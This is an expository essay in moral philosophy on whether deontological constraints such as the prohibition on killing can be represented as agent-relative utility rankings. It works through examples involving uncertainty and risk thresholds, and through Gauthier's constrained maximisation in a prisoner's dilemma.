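A shared ranking that puts one murder by Vera below five by Karl seems no better. If one murder by Vera were worse than five by Karl, then surely one by Karl would be better than five by Vera. So if they swapped places, the ranking would require Karl to kill one person to stop Vera from killing five, which the constraint forbids, since it applies to Karl as much as to Vera.

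Nair, in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, finds a gap in this argument. Vera's murder could rank so low because of her circumstances rather than because it is hers. For example, she would be killing to prevent murders, and this would count equally against Karl if they swapped places. Nair imagines a theory that greatly values refraining from murder with "clean hands", which means that the person would not murder even when other important goods were at stake. With enough weight on clean hands, the world in which Vera refuses is better than the world in which she kills, and everyone can share that ranking. This is redescription again, as with "takes the last apple", and Nair claims only that the result is not totally crazy.

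*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) uses a simpler case, where redescription doesn't help, to show that no shared ranking can represent the constraint. In one complete possible world Vera violates a right and Karl doesn't, and in another Karl violates a right and Vera doesn't. The constraint requires Vera to choose the second world if the choice is hers, and Karl to choose the first if the choice is his. Whether a shared ranking puts one world above the other or treats them as equally good, it permits at least one of the two people to choose the world in which he or she violates a right.

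Brown admits that this assumes Vera and Karl could face a choice between the same worlds. If Karl could bring about none of the worlds that Vera could, the argument fails.

Even if we accept the assumption, the constraint does not yet conflict with the popular idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, because if the two worlds are equally good, neither is best. Nair therefore constructs a more elaborate case. Two strangers, again called Vera and Karl, have each hired three assassins, and each sits alone in a room with a button. An automatic email will call off some of the assassins, depending on who presses their button. The table shows how many murders Vera and Karl will each have committed in each case.

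| | Karl doesn't press | Karl presses |
|---|---|---|
| Vera doesn't press | Vera 1, Karl 1 | Vera 3, Karl 0 |
| Vera presses | Vera 0, Karl 3 | Vera 2, Karl 2 |

Whatever Karl does, pressing spares Vera one murder and adds two to Karl's total. If she didn't press, she would commit a murder to prevent two of his, which the constraint forbids. So she should press, and Karl should press too, for the same reason. A shared ranking that matched these verdicts would have to put the outcome with four murders at the top and the one with two at the bottom. Yet Vera and Karl should both prefer committing one murder each to committing two each. According to Nair's principle of Unanimity, if everyone ought to prefer one outcome to another, the first is better. A shared ranking that reproduces the constraint in this case violates that principle, so it does not rank the outcomes by how good they are.

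Nair calls the example artificial, and one might doubt that failing to call off an assassin is just like killing someone. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that the constraint applies in the two rooms or that Unanimity, which is a very modest assumption, is true.

### A ranking for each person and each moment

The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. Amartya Sen proposed this in *Rights and Agency* (1982), an article that started a family of agent-relative theories. Suppose each person's ranking subtracts 100 for every murder that person commits and 1 for every murder by someone else. For Vera, killing the sixth stranger scores −100 and refusing scores −5, so she refuses. If she and Karl swapped places, Karl would refuse too. A bystander scores Vera's murder at −1 and Karl's five at −5, and may think Vera's refusal leads to the worse outcome while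 agreeing that she was right to refuse.

Brown concludes that there is no single thing, the good, which everyone ought to maximise, and that agent-relative theories give each person something different to maximise. On the opposing view, everyone maximises the same thing, just as two runners both aim to win although one succeeds only if the other fails. Brown tries to make this view precise by ranking pairs of a world and a person, so that the same world can have one position for Vera and another for Karl. But if one ranking of such pairs fits the constraint, many others do. Nobody ever has to choose between a world-for-Vera and a world-for-Karl, so we can change their relative positions without changing any verdict.

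This is a problem for a consequentialist who thinks morality consists in promoting a common good. It is much less of a problem for the claim that Vera's utility function can represent her constraint, because decision theory already gives each agent her own function.

The case is harder when Vera would be the killer either way. Suppose she works for the mafia and will murder five people next year unless she murders someone today, which would get her caught and locked up. She could decide not to murder anyone next year, but she knows she won't. A strict constraint still forbids today's murder. With the weights above, however, killing today scores −100 and refusing scores −500, so she kills today.

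To restore agreement, the ranking must also be relative to time. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder illustrates this with a rule against lying even to prevent many future lies. My lie now must count as many times worse than either other people's lies or my own later ones. Hammerton calls rules with this feature moment-relative. If Vera subtracts 100 for a murder she commits now and 1 for any other murder, including her own later ones, killing scores −100 and refusing scores −5, so she refuses.

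But her ranking will then reverse as time passes. Today she ranks five murders next year above one murder today. Next year, when she is about to commit the five, she will rank them below the earlier one and wish she had committed it. She will have learned nothing, and her values, in the ordinary sense, will be the same. The reversal follows from the constraint itself, unlike one caused by a change in taste.

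As with Marta's promise, high enough stakes outweigh any finite penalty. If committing a murder now lowers Vera's utility by 100, she will kill to prevent 101 other murders, so a finite penalty can represent only a constraint with exceptions. Schroeder mentions another way to model such exceptions, from the philosopher Frances Kamm. If killing is permissible only to save at least 50 people, we can describe this as an absolute constraint against killing to save fewer than 50. This builds the exception into the constraint, without weighing a murder against the lives saved.

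For a constraint with no exceptions, Dreier suggests giving the agent's own violations lexical priority. Vera compares two outcomes by the number of murders she would be committing now, and considers other murders only to break ties. This doesn't require infinite utilities if outcomes are certain. Let her utility be −m − n/(n + 1), where m is the number of murders she commits now and n is the number of other murders. Killing the sixth stranger gives −1. Refusing gives −5/6 with five victims, and it stays above −1 however many victims there are. But the formula is absurd as a measure of how bad murders are. The first murder by someone else lowers her utility by half a point and the thousandth by about a millionth of a point, so Vera would prefer a coin toss between no murders and a thousand murders to the certainty of one.

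### A recipe and a theorem

These repairs are special cases of a general method, which Douglas Portmore calls the Footian Procedure after the philosopher Philippa Foot. In each choice, the procedure ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. If the original theory holds that some permitted acts are morally better than others, the procedure ranks their outcomes in the same order. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy consequentializes the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. It ranks outcomes in which the agent violates no commandment above those in which she violates one. The new theory forbids the same lies and murders, but it explains why they are wrong in terms of their outcomes, without reference to God.

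If a choice includes at least one permitted act, we can always rank its outcomes to match the verdicts by putting the permitted acts' outcomes joint first. It is less obvious that the rankings for different choices will be consistent with one another. In *Act and value*, Oddie and Milne (1991) prove that, given any set of claims about which acts are required, permitted or forbidden, we can assign values to outcomes so that maximising expected value yields exactly those claims. Their theorem, which Nair summarises, assumes finitely many agents and times but allows any number of possible worlds. At each world and time, an agent has finitely many acts to choose from, and each act has finitely many possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. The ordering of outcomes must be transitive and meet a few other formal conditions.

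Since the values are the same for everyone, the theorem seems to contradict Brown's argument about Vera and Karl. Oddie and Milne avoid the conflict by denying that anyone can genuinely act in cases like Brown's. Nair finds this implausible.

Nair's main objection is that the theorem shows only that some suitable ordering exists, not that it ranks outcomes by how good they are. "Worse than" is also a transitive ordering, so the theorem equally supports a perverse theory on which you have most reason to do whatever has the *worst* expected outcome. You should not punch John in the face, and the perverse theory agrees, provided that leaving him alone has the worse outcome. Leaving him alone does not have the worse outcome, and the theorem gives us no reason to think it does. Likewise, the numbers that reproduce Vera's refusal may not measure anything she wants or values.

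### Verdicts that no ranking fits

Brown's two-world case is part of a more general result. He represents a moral theory by the acts it permits in each possible choice from a finite set of worlds. He proves that these verdicts come from maximising one complete, transitive ranking, shared by everyone, if and only if they meet three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if a world is permissible for one person choosing from a set of worlds, it is permissible for anyone choosing from the same set.
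- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong when both are available, then y is wrong whenever x is available.

Giving each person her own ranking removes the need for agent neutrality. The other two conditions still apply, even to one person at one moment.

Theories with absolute prohibitions easily produce moral dilemmas. Suppose that breaking a promise is always wrong and that Marta has promised to sell her piano to Owen and also to his sister. She can sell it to Owen, sell it to his sister or keep it, and all three are wrong. But a complete ranking of the three outcomes always puts at least one at the top, which makes it permissible.

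Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible, so it doesn't matter if we can't consequentialize it. Martin Peterson suggests ranking the outcomes in a circle, so that each of Marta's options is worse than another. That gives the right verdicts, but no utility function can represent a circular ranking, because three numbers can't each be smaller than the next if the last must also be smaller than the first.

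Another suggestion is to leave gaps in the ranking. If the two sales are incomparable, neither is at least as good as every alternative, so perhaps both are wrong. Brown disagrees. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Great Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You could complain if some other sight were more impressive. But if Stonehenge is merely incomparable with the cathedral, he has kept his promise. Similarly, an act is one of the best available if no alternative is better, and a consequentialist can't forbid one of the best acts.

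Dominance fails for theories that permit whatever is good enough. In Brown's example, an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. When the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the cut-off is 96, so producing 100 is permissible and producing 80 is wrong. If an option that produces 60 replaces the one that produces 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so producing 80 becomes permissible even though the option that produces 100 is still available. A single ranking of the outcomes cannot put 80 below 100 in the first choice and level with it in the second.

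These are menu-dependent choices like the polite guest's, and Dietrich and List agree that no ranking fits them unless we redescribe the options in an unilluminating way. Their own models can accommodate both kinds of exception because they also specify which properties matter. In the good-enough theory, what matters is whether an option produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as every alternative, and the same option can do so in one choice but not in another. They model Nozick's contrast with a single list of properties, the rights that the agent would violate by choosing an option. A theory that minimises violations ranks smaller sets of violated rights above larger ones. A stricter theory ranks the empty set above every other set and makes no further comparisons, so it permits no option if each one violates some right.

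We can represent Vera's refusal despite these limits. A person who thinks that killing is always wrong, and who can always avoid it, can have a ranking that matches her constraint in every choice she faces. The limits matter for the stronger claim that *every* moral constraint is a preference in another form.

### Does the ranking explain the verdict?

A ranking that matches Vera's constraint perfectly may still not explain why she must not kill the sixth stranger. If we built the ranking with the Footian Procedure, killing leads to her lowest-ranked outcome only because killing is forbidden, so the ranking can't explain why it is forbidden. W. D. Ross made a similar objection in 1939. He thought that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise, so their badness can't be what makes it wrong.

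How serious this is depends on why one wants the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes notational, earnest and pragmatic motives for consequentializing.

Dreier is motivated by the belief that a theory of constraints and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in different words, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Suppose one person says that equality makes an outcome good, and another says that equality doesn't make the outcome good but does help make it right to bring about. If equality plays the same role in all their decisions, Dreier sees no real disagreement between them. He doesn't claim that the consequentialist ranking improves on the original theory, so it is no objection to his view that the ranking is gimmicky or explains nothing.

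The translation also works in reverse, which is a problem for this view if we want to know whether constraints are really preferences. We can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by keeping Kant's principle that right acts show proper respect for humanity, and adding that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises pleasure. The result agrees with utilitarianism about every act, but few people would conclude that utilitarians are Kantians. We could equally recast Kant's theory as one about God's will. Dreier accepts that translation works in both directions. So writing Vera's constraint as a ranking does not make it any more of a preference.

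His view also requires that "best outcome" mean little more than "the outcome one should choose". Schroeder answers with a theory that Nozick considered, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but may never sacrifice one human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one creature's happiness against another's, whereas the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who accepts this theory therefore has good reason to count happiness, but not the constraint, as part of goodness.

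Combining the goodness of an act's result and the wrongness of the act in one ranking can hide the difference between them. If a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, many people would say that the result is better than if the doctor had respected the parents' decision, but that the act is still wrong. A combined ranking has to place the act below every permitted one, perhaps next to giving slightly too little to charity, and you can't tell from its position that it did more good than the alternatives. Schroeder's reply seems right to both methodological purists and ordinary moralists, since both can describe the doctor's act without first deciding how to rank it.

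Portmore finds it compelling that we are always permitted to bring about the outcome we have most reason to prefer, and he wants a theory that keeps this idea without utilitarianism's unpopular verdicts. He and Dreier can't both be right, as Schroeder observes, because a theory can't be more attractive than its counterpart if the two are the same view.

Brown's limits matter little to an earnest consequentializer, who need not match every verdict of every theory but does need a ranking that is plausible in its own right. Mark Schroeder argues that "good relative to Vera" is a technical notion with no clear connection to ordinary goodness, so a theory that uses it loses what made consequentialism attractive. Portmore instead talks about what Vera ought to prefer, which is easier to understand. For example, most of us think that a parent ought to prefer that a lifeguard save her own child,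 even if the lifeguard ought to save a larger group instead.

Portmore begins with our judgements about what people ought to do and what they ought to prefer, and revises both until they agree, so he doesn't derive the ranking from the verdicts either. If a theory requires a mother to turn her daughter in to the police, and we think she ought to prefer not to, one of these judgements has to change. In Vera's case, his independent reason for the ranking is that people have a special responsibility for their own acts. She would have more to blame herself for if she killed one person than if she failed to stop Karl from killing five.

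Howard objects that this bases the constraint on the wrong person. He argues that Vera should refuse because the sixth stranger's value as a person rules out using that stranger as a mere means. On Portmore's account, she refuses because she ought to prefer not to kill anyone herself, which Howard considers self-indulgent when five people will die as a result. Portmore replies that the ranking can itself depend on the stranger's value. Vera ought to prefer not to use the stranger as a means because the stranger is owed respect. The outcome in which she kills therefore ranks lower for her, and that is why killing the stranger is wrong.

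The reply shows that the victim can be part of the explanation, but it is less clear why the explanation needs the ranking. If Vera must respect the stranger, and killing the stranger would be disrespectful, that seems enough to make the killing wrong, whatever she ought to prefer.

If Vera wanted to keep her record as clean as possible, she would murder one person today to avoid murdering five next year. The constraint forbids this, so a ranking that matches the constraint cannot express a concern for her record. Portmore's appeal to special responsibility doesn't support that ranking either, because Vera is just as responsible for next year's murders as for today's. A more promising reason for the ranking is that she would be using today's victim to reduce her later total, which concerns how she treats the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether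 earnest consequentializers can explain such cases.

Kamm's account of constraints is even harder to put into a ranking. She thinks people are inviolable, meaning that it is impermissible to violate them in certain ways. Karl wouldn't make five people any less inviolable by violating them, so Vera can't protect their inviolability by killing someone. Schroeder points out that counting violations as bad in a ranking is not the same as valuing inviolability.

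The pragmatic motive is more modest. Seth Lazar consequentializes his theory of duty so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when information is imperfect. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele build similar models and admit that these misrepresent or obscure the reasons behind the verdicts. Howard's objection therefore doesn't affect them. They still need the ranking to match the verdicts, so Brown's limits apply. They also need to show that the method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

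Schroeder gives an example of those drawbacks from health economics. Cost-effectiveness analyses can account for how benefits are distributed, but the simplest version only adds them up. Economists rarely use anything else, even when they agree that distribution matters, and officials often rely on the results without knowing what they leave out.

The framework can also raise questions that need no answer in a theory of duty. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a believer in duties would rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or to be morally neutral. For some followers of Kant, no such act exists, because whether an act fulfils an obligation depends on its maxim (the principle on which the person acts) and not on how things turn out.

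## An act with a small chance of killing an innocent person

Vera knew that doing what the mafia demanded would kill an innocent stranger. People are seldom so certain. Someone who drives a friend to the airport may hit a pedestrian, and a jury that convicts a defendant may be punishing the wrong person. If an agent accepts an absolute constraint against killing the innocent, her utility function must assign such a killing a utility that also ranks her options correctly when the killing is only possible.

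Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the problem with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and Ines can prevent it only by shooting the skier with a rifle. She believes that she should shoot a skier who is trying to kill the ten, but that she must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. She thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that this skier is unaware, and so innocent.

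### Finite penalties

Suppose each life saved adds 1 to Ines's utility, killing an innocent skier subtracts 100, and killing a guilty one makes no difference. Saving 101 lives outweighs this penalty, as it does Vera's penalty of the same size, so Ines would shoot to save 101 people even if she knew the skier was innocent. If the skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the expected penalty is 0.04 × 100 = 4, so she shoots to save the ten, and would do so to save as few as five.

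Huemer (2010) favours this approach in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If there is a reason of weight W against an act that is certain to break a constraint, there is a reason of weight p × W against an act that has a chance p of breaking it. This suits people who think rights matter a great deal but can be outweighed in extreme circumstances. It doesn't suit Ines, who thinks no number of lives would justify killing someone she knows to be innocent.

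A larger penalty creates a new problem. If the penalty is a million, she will not knowingly kill an innocent person to save 999,999 others. But a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person then counts as much as 40,000 deaths, so she lets the ten die unless the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. The philosopher Alexander Pruss makes this objection using the example of someone who is 99 per cent sure that no constraint forbids an act that would save ten thousand people. He can understand a person of principle who refuses to break a constraint knowingly, but finds it very implausible to refuse because of a 1 per cent chance that the act breaks one.

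Another option is to limit the value of saving lives. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), by Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach, defends absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this works. Suppose that the value of saving lives approaches but never exceeds 100 as the number of lives grows, and that killing an innocent person has a value of -1,000. Then no number of lives saved justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number justifies any risk of doing so below 10 per cent. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, find a similar limit promising for weighing a risk to one person's life against any number of minor ailments.

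Suppose, for example, that saving n people is worth 100n/(n + 10) to Ines. Saving ten is worth 50 and the expected penalty is 40, so she shoots. Now add a second skier, on a different path, who threatens another ten people and also has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Saving all twenty is worth about 67, so the second shot would add only 17 in value but another 40 in expected penalty. Ines shoots one skier and leaves the other group to die, although the two groups were in the same position.

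Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks why a benefit to one person should count for less because others benefit too. He answers that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong. This could explain why a rescue is worth less if it involves killing an innocent person, but it is harder to see how it explains why saving ten people should be worth less once ten others are safe.

Pruss has a second case that causes trouble even with a limit on the value of lives. A bomb has a 1 per cent chance of working and killing a million people. Disarming it carries a separate 1 per cent chance of violating a constraint. Pruss thinks you should disarm it. With the numbers above, however, disarming it gains at most 1 (1 per cent of 100) and loses 10 (1 per cent of 1,000). Whatever the numbers, if the values of lives saved and constraints broken simply add up, dividing both probabilities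 by a hundred can't change which is larger. So an agent who maximises expected utility, and who would not kill one innocent person to save a million, must also leave the bomb alone.

### Infinite penalties and lexical priority

If no finite penalty is large enough, Ines could try an infinite one, as Colyvan, Cox and Steele do in their model of absolute duties. But 4 per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, and so is a billionth of it. An act that is almost certainly harmless therefore has the same expected value as one that is certain to be murder, a result Tarsney calls "Pascalian paralysis" in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. The model also assigns plus infinity to fulfilling an absolute duty, so an act with some chance of fulfilling one duty and some chance of violating another has no defined expected value.

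Lexical priority, which Dreier proposed for cases like Vera's, avoids infinite numbers. Ines gives each outcome a pair of numbers. The first is −1 if she has killed an innocent person and 0 otherwise, and the second is the number of lives she has saved. She compares her options by the expected value of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Shooting scores −0.04 on the first number and refusing scores 0, so she refuses. She would also refuse if the chance of innocence were one in a billion and the avalanche were about to bury a city. She can still choose to save lives when her options are equally risky, but even the slightest difference in risk outweighs any number of lives.

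Her ranking violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Let A be the outcome in which she kills an innocent person, B the one in which the ten die, and C the one in which she saves them without killing anyone innocent. She ranks C above B and B above A. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. But Ines ranks every gamble with any chance of A below B, and removing that chance leaves only C, which she ranks above B. So the theorem cannot provide a utility function for her.

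*The Asymmetry Argument* (Peterson 2008) suggests that Kant and Nozick would have rejected the continuity axiom for this reason, but adds that a different kind of representation is still available. In 1954 Hausner dropped continuity, strengthened independence and showed that lists of numbers, compared in order like Ines's pairs, can represent the resulting preferences. So lexical priority accurately represents someone who thinks that any avoidable risk of killing an innocent person is too much, though hardly anyone who drives a car can think this, because driving carries such a risk.

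Some absolutists respond by forbidding only *intentional* harm to the innocent. A driver doesn't intend to hit anyone, so even a prohibition that tolerates no risk would still permit driving. Huemer replies that this restriction doesn't help when someone intends to harm a particular person and is unsure whether that person is innocent, which is Ines's situation.

Lee-Stronach has elsewhere combined lexical priority with a rule that lets agents ignore very small probabilities. Barrington objects that what such rules allow depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose Ines ignores any possibility that is less than 3 per cent likely. She can't ignore a 4 per cent chance that the skier is innocent. But if she divides it into a 2 per cent chance that the skier is lost and a 2 per cent chance that the skier is a reckless beginner, she can ignore both.

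### A limit on the risk

Ines might instead set a limit of 5 per cent. She never shoots if the risk is above the limit, and if it is below, she weighs it against the lives she could save. This gives her the verdicts she wants about one skier. She may shoot at 4 per cent, but she may not shoot a skier she knows to be innocent, whatever the stakes.

Each shot carries a 4 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, so the probability limit allows either one on its own. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so the limit forbids shooting both. This is Smith and Jackson's main objection to probability thresholds. The limit violates Huemer's principle that if it is appropriate to do one thing whether or not you do another, and vice versa, then it is appropriate to do both. The limit on the value of lives also led Ines to shoot only one skier,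 but it didn't violate this principle, because firing the first shot reduced the value of the second.

One reply is to judge each shot separately and ignore the total risk. Smith and Jackson then suppose that Ines can kill both skiers with one bullet, which is a single act with a 7.84 per cent risk of killing an innocent person. It would be odd if she were permitted to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

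Tarsney answers that Ines still makes two choices, one about each skier, even if she carries them out with one movement. He compares her to someone facing four buttons, where one sends a friend a white lie, another steals money for charity, a third does both and the last does neither. Pressing the third button settles two moral questions at once. But suppose Ines can't shoot the skiers separately, and must either kill both with one bullet or leave both alone. Now she has only one choice, and the limit forbids the shot. So whether she may fire a single bullet through both skiers depends on whether she could have used two. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, though he thinks absolutists can't avoid some result of this kind.

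A different reply is to apply the limit to the whole plan. Ines may shoot either skier, but once she has shot one she may not shoot the other. This removes the inconsistency and may seem sensible for two shots. Huemer tests it on criminal trials. Suppose every conviction carries a 0.005 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent, which is a thousandth of the limit. The total risk would pass 5 per cent after little more than a thousand convictions, and a large country would have to stop punishing anyone. If each juror instead counts only the trials he or she has served on, an experienced juror needs stronger evidence than a new one to convict the same defendant.

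*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) applies the limit to each potential victim instead. Neither skier faces more than a 4 per cent risk of being wrongly killed, so Ines may shoot both, whether she uses one bullet or two. Courts can also keep working, because no defendant's risk grows when other people stand trial.

Huemer objects that a limit on each person's risk makes it too easy to comply by spreading the risk over more people. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways, both of which would save far more lives than they take. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. The rule forbids shooting the man, whose risk is over the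 limit, but allows the missile, because no inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk above 10 per cent.

All these versions also need a reason for choosing 5 per cent rather than 4 or 6. Tarsney derives one threshold from the order of the outcomes alone. Suppose you have tickets to a game this afternoon but vaguely remember promising to help a friend paint her house. From worst to best, the outcomes are breaking a promise, painting when you hadn't promised, going to the game when you hadn't promised, and keeping a promise. If the chance that you promised is at least 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level on this scale, and more likely to reach some of them. Painting is then the better choice, whatever numbers you assign to the outcomes in this order. Below 50 per cent, the game is more likely to reach the third level, so the argument no longer applies.

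This is a good argument for a minimum of caution, but it sets the same threshold for white lies as for punishing the innocent. A judge who relied on it alone could convict someone who had a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney therefore leaves room for stricter principles, and Ines's 5 per cent would have to come from one of those.

A fixed limit is also unhelpful when every option exceeds it. If Ines must choose between a 6 per cent and a 60 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, the limit forbids both and gives her no reason to prefer the smaller. Lee-Stronach proves that this problem affects any rule that permits some risky acts and absolutely forbids others without comparing each act with its alternatives.

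Pruss suggests why small risks might differ in kind from knowing violations. He guesses that constraints come from the wrongness of setting one's will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life. Someone who kills knowingly does this, but someone who takes a small risk of killing does not. This might also explain why a court may convict thousands of people while knowing that a few are probably innocent, since it doesn't set its will against any of them. The suggestion gives a reason for having a threshold, but leaves open how likely a death must be before taking the risk amounts to setting one's will against a life.

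### Rules for imposing risk

Some philosophers look for a separate rule about exposing people to danger instead of assigning a number to the violation. Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes that we may expose a person to a risk if and only if doing so belongs to a fair social practice of risk-taking from which that person benefits. Driving can pass this test because the people drivers endanger also benefit from roads. Ines's shot is harder to assess because an innocent skier may gain nothing from a practice of shooting suspects.

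A forum post from May 2026, *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, discusses a case from the philosopher Kowalczyk that challenges rules of this type. Three people are shut in suitcases, one on a bridge and two in danger below, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge kills the person inside and saves the other two. This lowers each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so all three would vote for it. A rule based on everyone's prospects therefore permits the push, even though the push is certain to kill an innocent person. If you opened the suitcase and saw who was inside, the push would no longer be in that person's interest, so you would have a reason not to look.

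Lazar keeps the numbers in his deontological decision theory, which is meant to determine when an act is permissible given imperfect information. But he calls his interest in ranking outcomes "purely instrumental", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The −1,000 for killing an innocent skier would then represent the strength of the objection to killing, without being the reason for that objection.

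Lazar also thinks the usual decision rule has to change. In *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options*, he argues that morality often permits us to favour or sacrifice our own interests even when this is worse overall. If shooting would put Ines herself in the avalanche's path, she might be permitted either to shoot or to run. A rule that requires her to maximise expected value allows both only if they tie, and adjusting the values of the outcomes is not enough to fix this.

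Other critics doubt that expected utility can work here even as a device. Suppose Ines shoots a skier who has a 50 per cent chance of being innocent, and the skier turns out to be guilty. The result is the same as if she had been almost sure of the skier's guilt, but many people would say that she acted recklessly and wrongly. One could try to redescribe the outcome as "kills a guilty skier recklessly", but its utility would then depend on the probabilities of the other outcomes, and the standard theory requires an outcome's utility to be independent of those probabilities.

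How well a utility function handles changing probabilities therefore depends on which constraint it is meant to represent. A finite penalty passes the test of same choices under change if the constraint has exceptions and its force shrinks in proportion to the risk. Lexical priority passes for someone who wants to minimise the risk above all else, but it requires something other than an ordinary utility function. Ines wants to take small risks but never to kill knowingly. Limiting the value of lives gives her both verdicts when there is one skier and she is sure to save the ten, but it gives the wrong verdict with a second skier or with Pruss's bomb. A fixed probability limit fails when she combines two acts that it allows separately.

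Moving the constraint from the utility function to a separate rule doesn't remove the difficulty, because the rule must also specify how much risk is too much. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, points out that a driver is allowed to run some risk of killing someone just to buy popcorn and chocolate, but if enough people make enough such trips, somebody is sure to die for trivial benefits. A rule applied to each trip separately allows all of them, while a rule applied to their combined risk may forbid driving altogether.

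## Gauthier's constrained maximiser in the prisoner's dilemma

Vera and Ines already believe that they must not kill innocent people, and the problem is to find a utility function that matches their belief. In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) starts instead with people who have no moral beliefs and argues that they have good reason to accept moral constraints. His is the best-known reductionist contract theory, a type of theory that derives moral constraints from what people with non-moral preferences would agree to. *Occurrent Contractarianism* (Murray 1995) defends another theory of this type and describes the project as building morality "from purely amoral grounds".

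Gauthier therefore can't give his agents a dislike of breaking agreements. He assumes that they are "non-tuistic", meaning that they take no interest in the interests of the people they deal with. Moore explains that this starting point is attractive because nobody doubts that self-interest can motivate, so if moral rules further our interests, it is easy to see why we should follow them. The agents need not be selfish, though. Morris and Ripstein point out in *Practical Rationality and Preference* that a person's interests need not be interests in herself. She might drive a hard bargain to raise money for a hospital.

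Gauthier also requires preferences to be "considered", meaning that they show in a person's attitudes as well as her behaviour and rest on enough experience and reflection. Murray objects that this brings in outside standards, and that an agent could ask why she should give those standards more weight than her actual preferences. The objection matters if "considered" preferences are the ones a moralist would like people to have. It matters less for the argument below, which works for any preferences that rank the four outcomes in the order a prisoner's dilemma requires.

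Mintoff divides Gauthier's theory into an account of what rational bargainers would agree to and an account of why they would keep their agreement. The constraint on preferences is part of the second account.

### Two parcels

Suppose Nadia grows coffee and Tom grows tea. They agree to swap by post, each sending a sealed parcel on the same day. Either could send an empty parcel, no court would take the case, and they will never deal with each other again. The table gives Nadia's payoff first and Tom's second.

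| | Tom sends tea | Tom sends an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia sends coffee | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Nadia sends an empty box | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If Tom sends tea, Nadia gets 1 by cheating and 2/3 by keeping the agreement. If he sends nothing, she gets 1/3 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. So she does better by cheating whatever he does, and the same is true for him. They end up with 1/3 each, although they could have had 2/3 each by keeping the agreement. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

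Why Nadia should keep her word is an old question. In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century work by Thomas Hobbes, a character called the Foole thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) traces Gauthier's argument back to Hobbes's reply. Gauthier compares straightforward and constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people she takes to be constrained too, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. She protects herself from exploitation by sending an empty box to anyone she expects to cheat.

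If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would swap with one another and get a utility of 2/3, while straightforward maximisers would find no partners and get 1/3. If dispositions were invisible, straightforward maximisers would do better, since they could pass for honest traders. Gauthier thinks real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

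To work out when constraint pays, he sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff for the victim at 0. He writes u″ for the payoff when both co-operate and u′ for the payoff when both defect, so that 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. He then uses three probabilities:

- p is the chance that two constrained people who meet will recognise each other and co-operate.
- q is the chance that a constrained person who meets a straightforward maximiser will wrongly trust him.
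- r is the share of constrained people in the population.

Everyone can count on u′ as a starting point. A constrained person meets another with probability r and, if they recognise each other, gains u″ − u′. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r and, if she trusts him, loses u′. Her expected utility is therefore

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains only when he meets a constrained person who trusts him. His expected utility is

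u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint pays when the first sum is larger than the second. Subtracting u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first fraction on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from co-operating. The second accounts for what constrained people lose to cheats, and it grows as constrained people become rarer. In the parcel game, u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3. If half the population is constrained, the fractions are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q.

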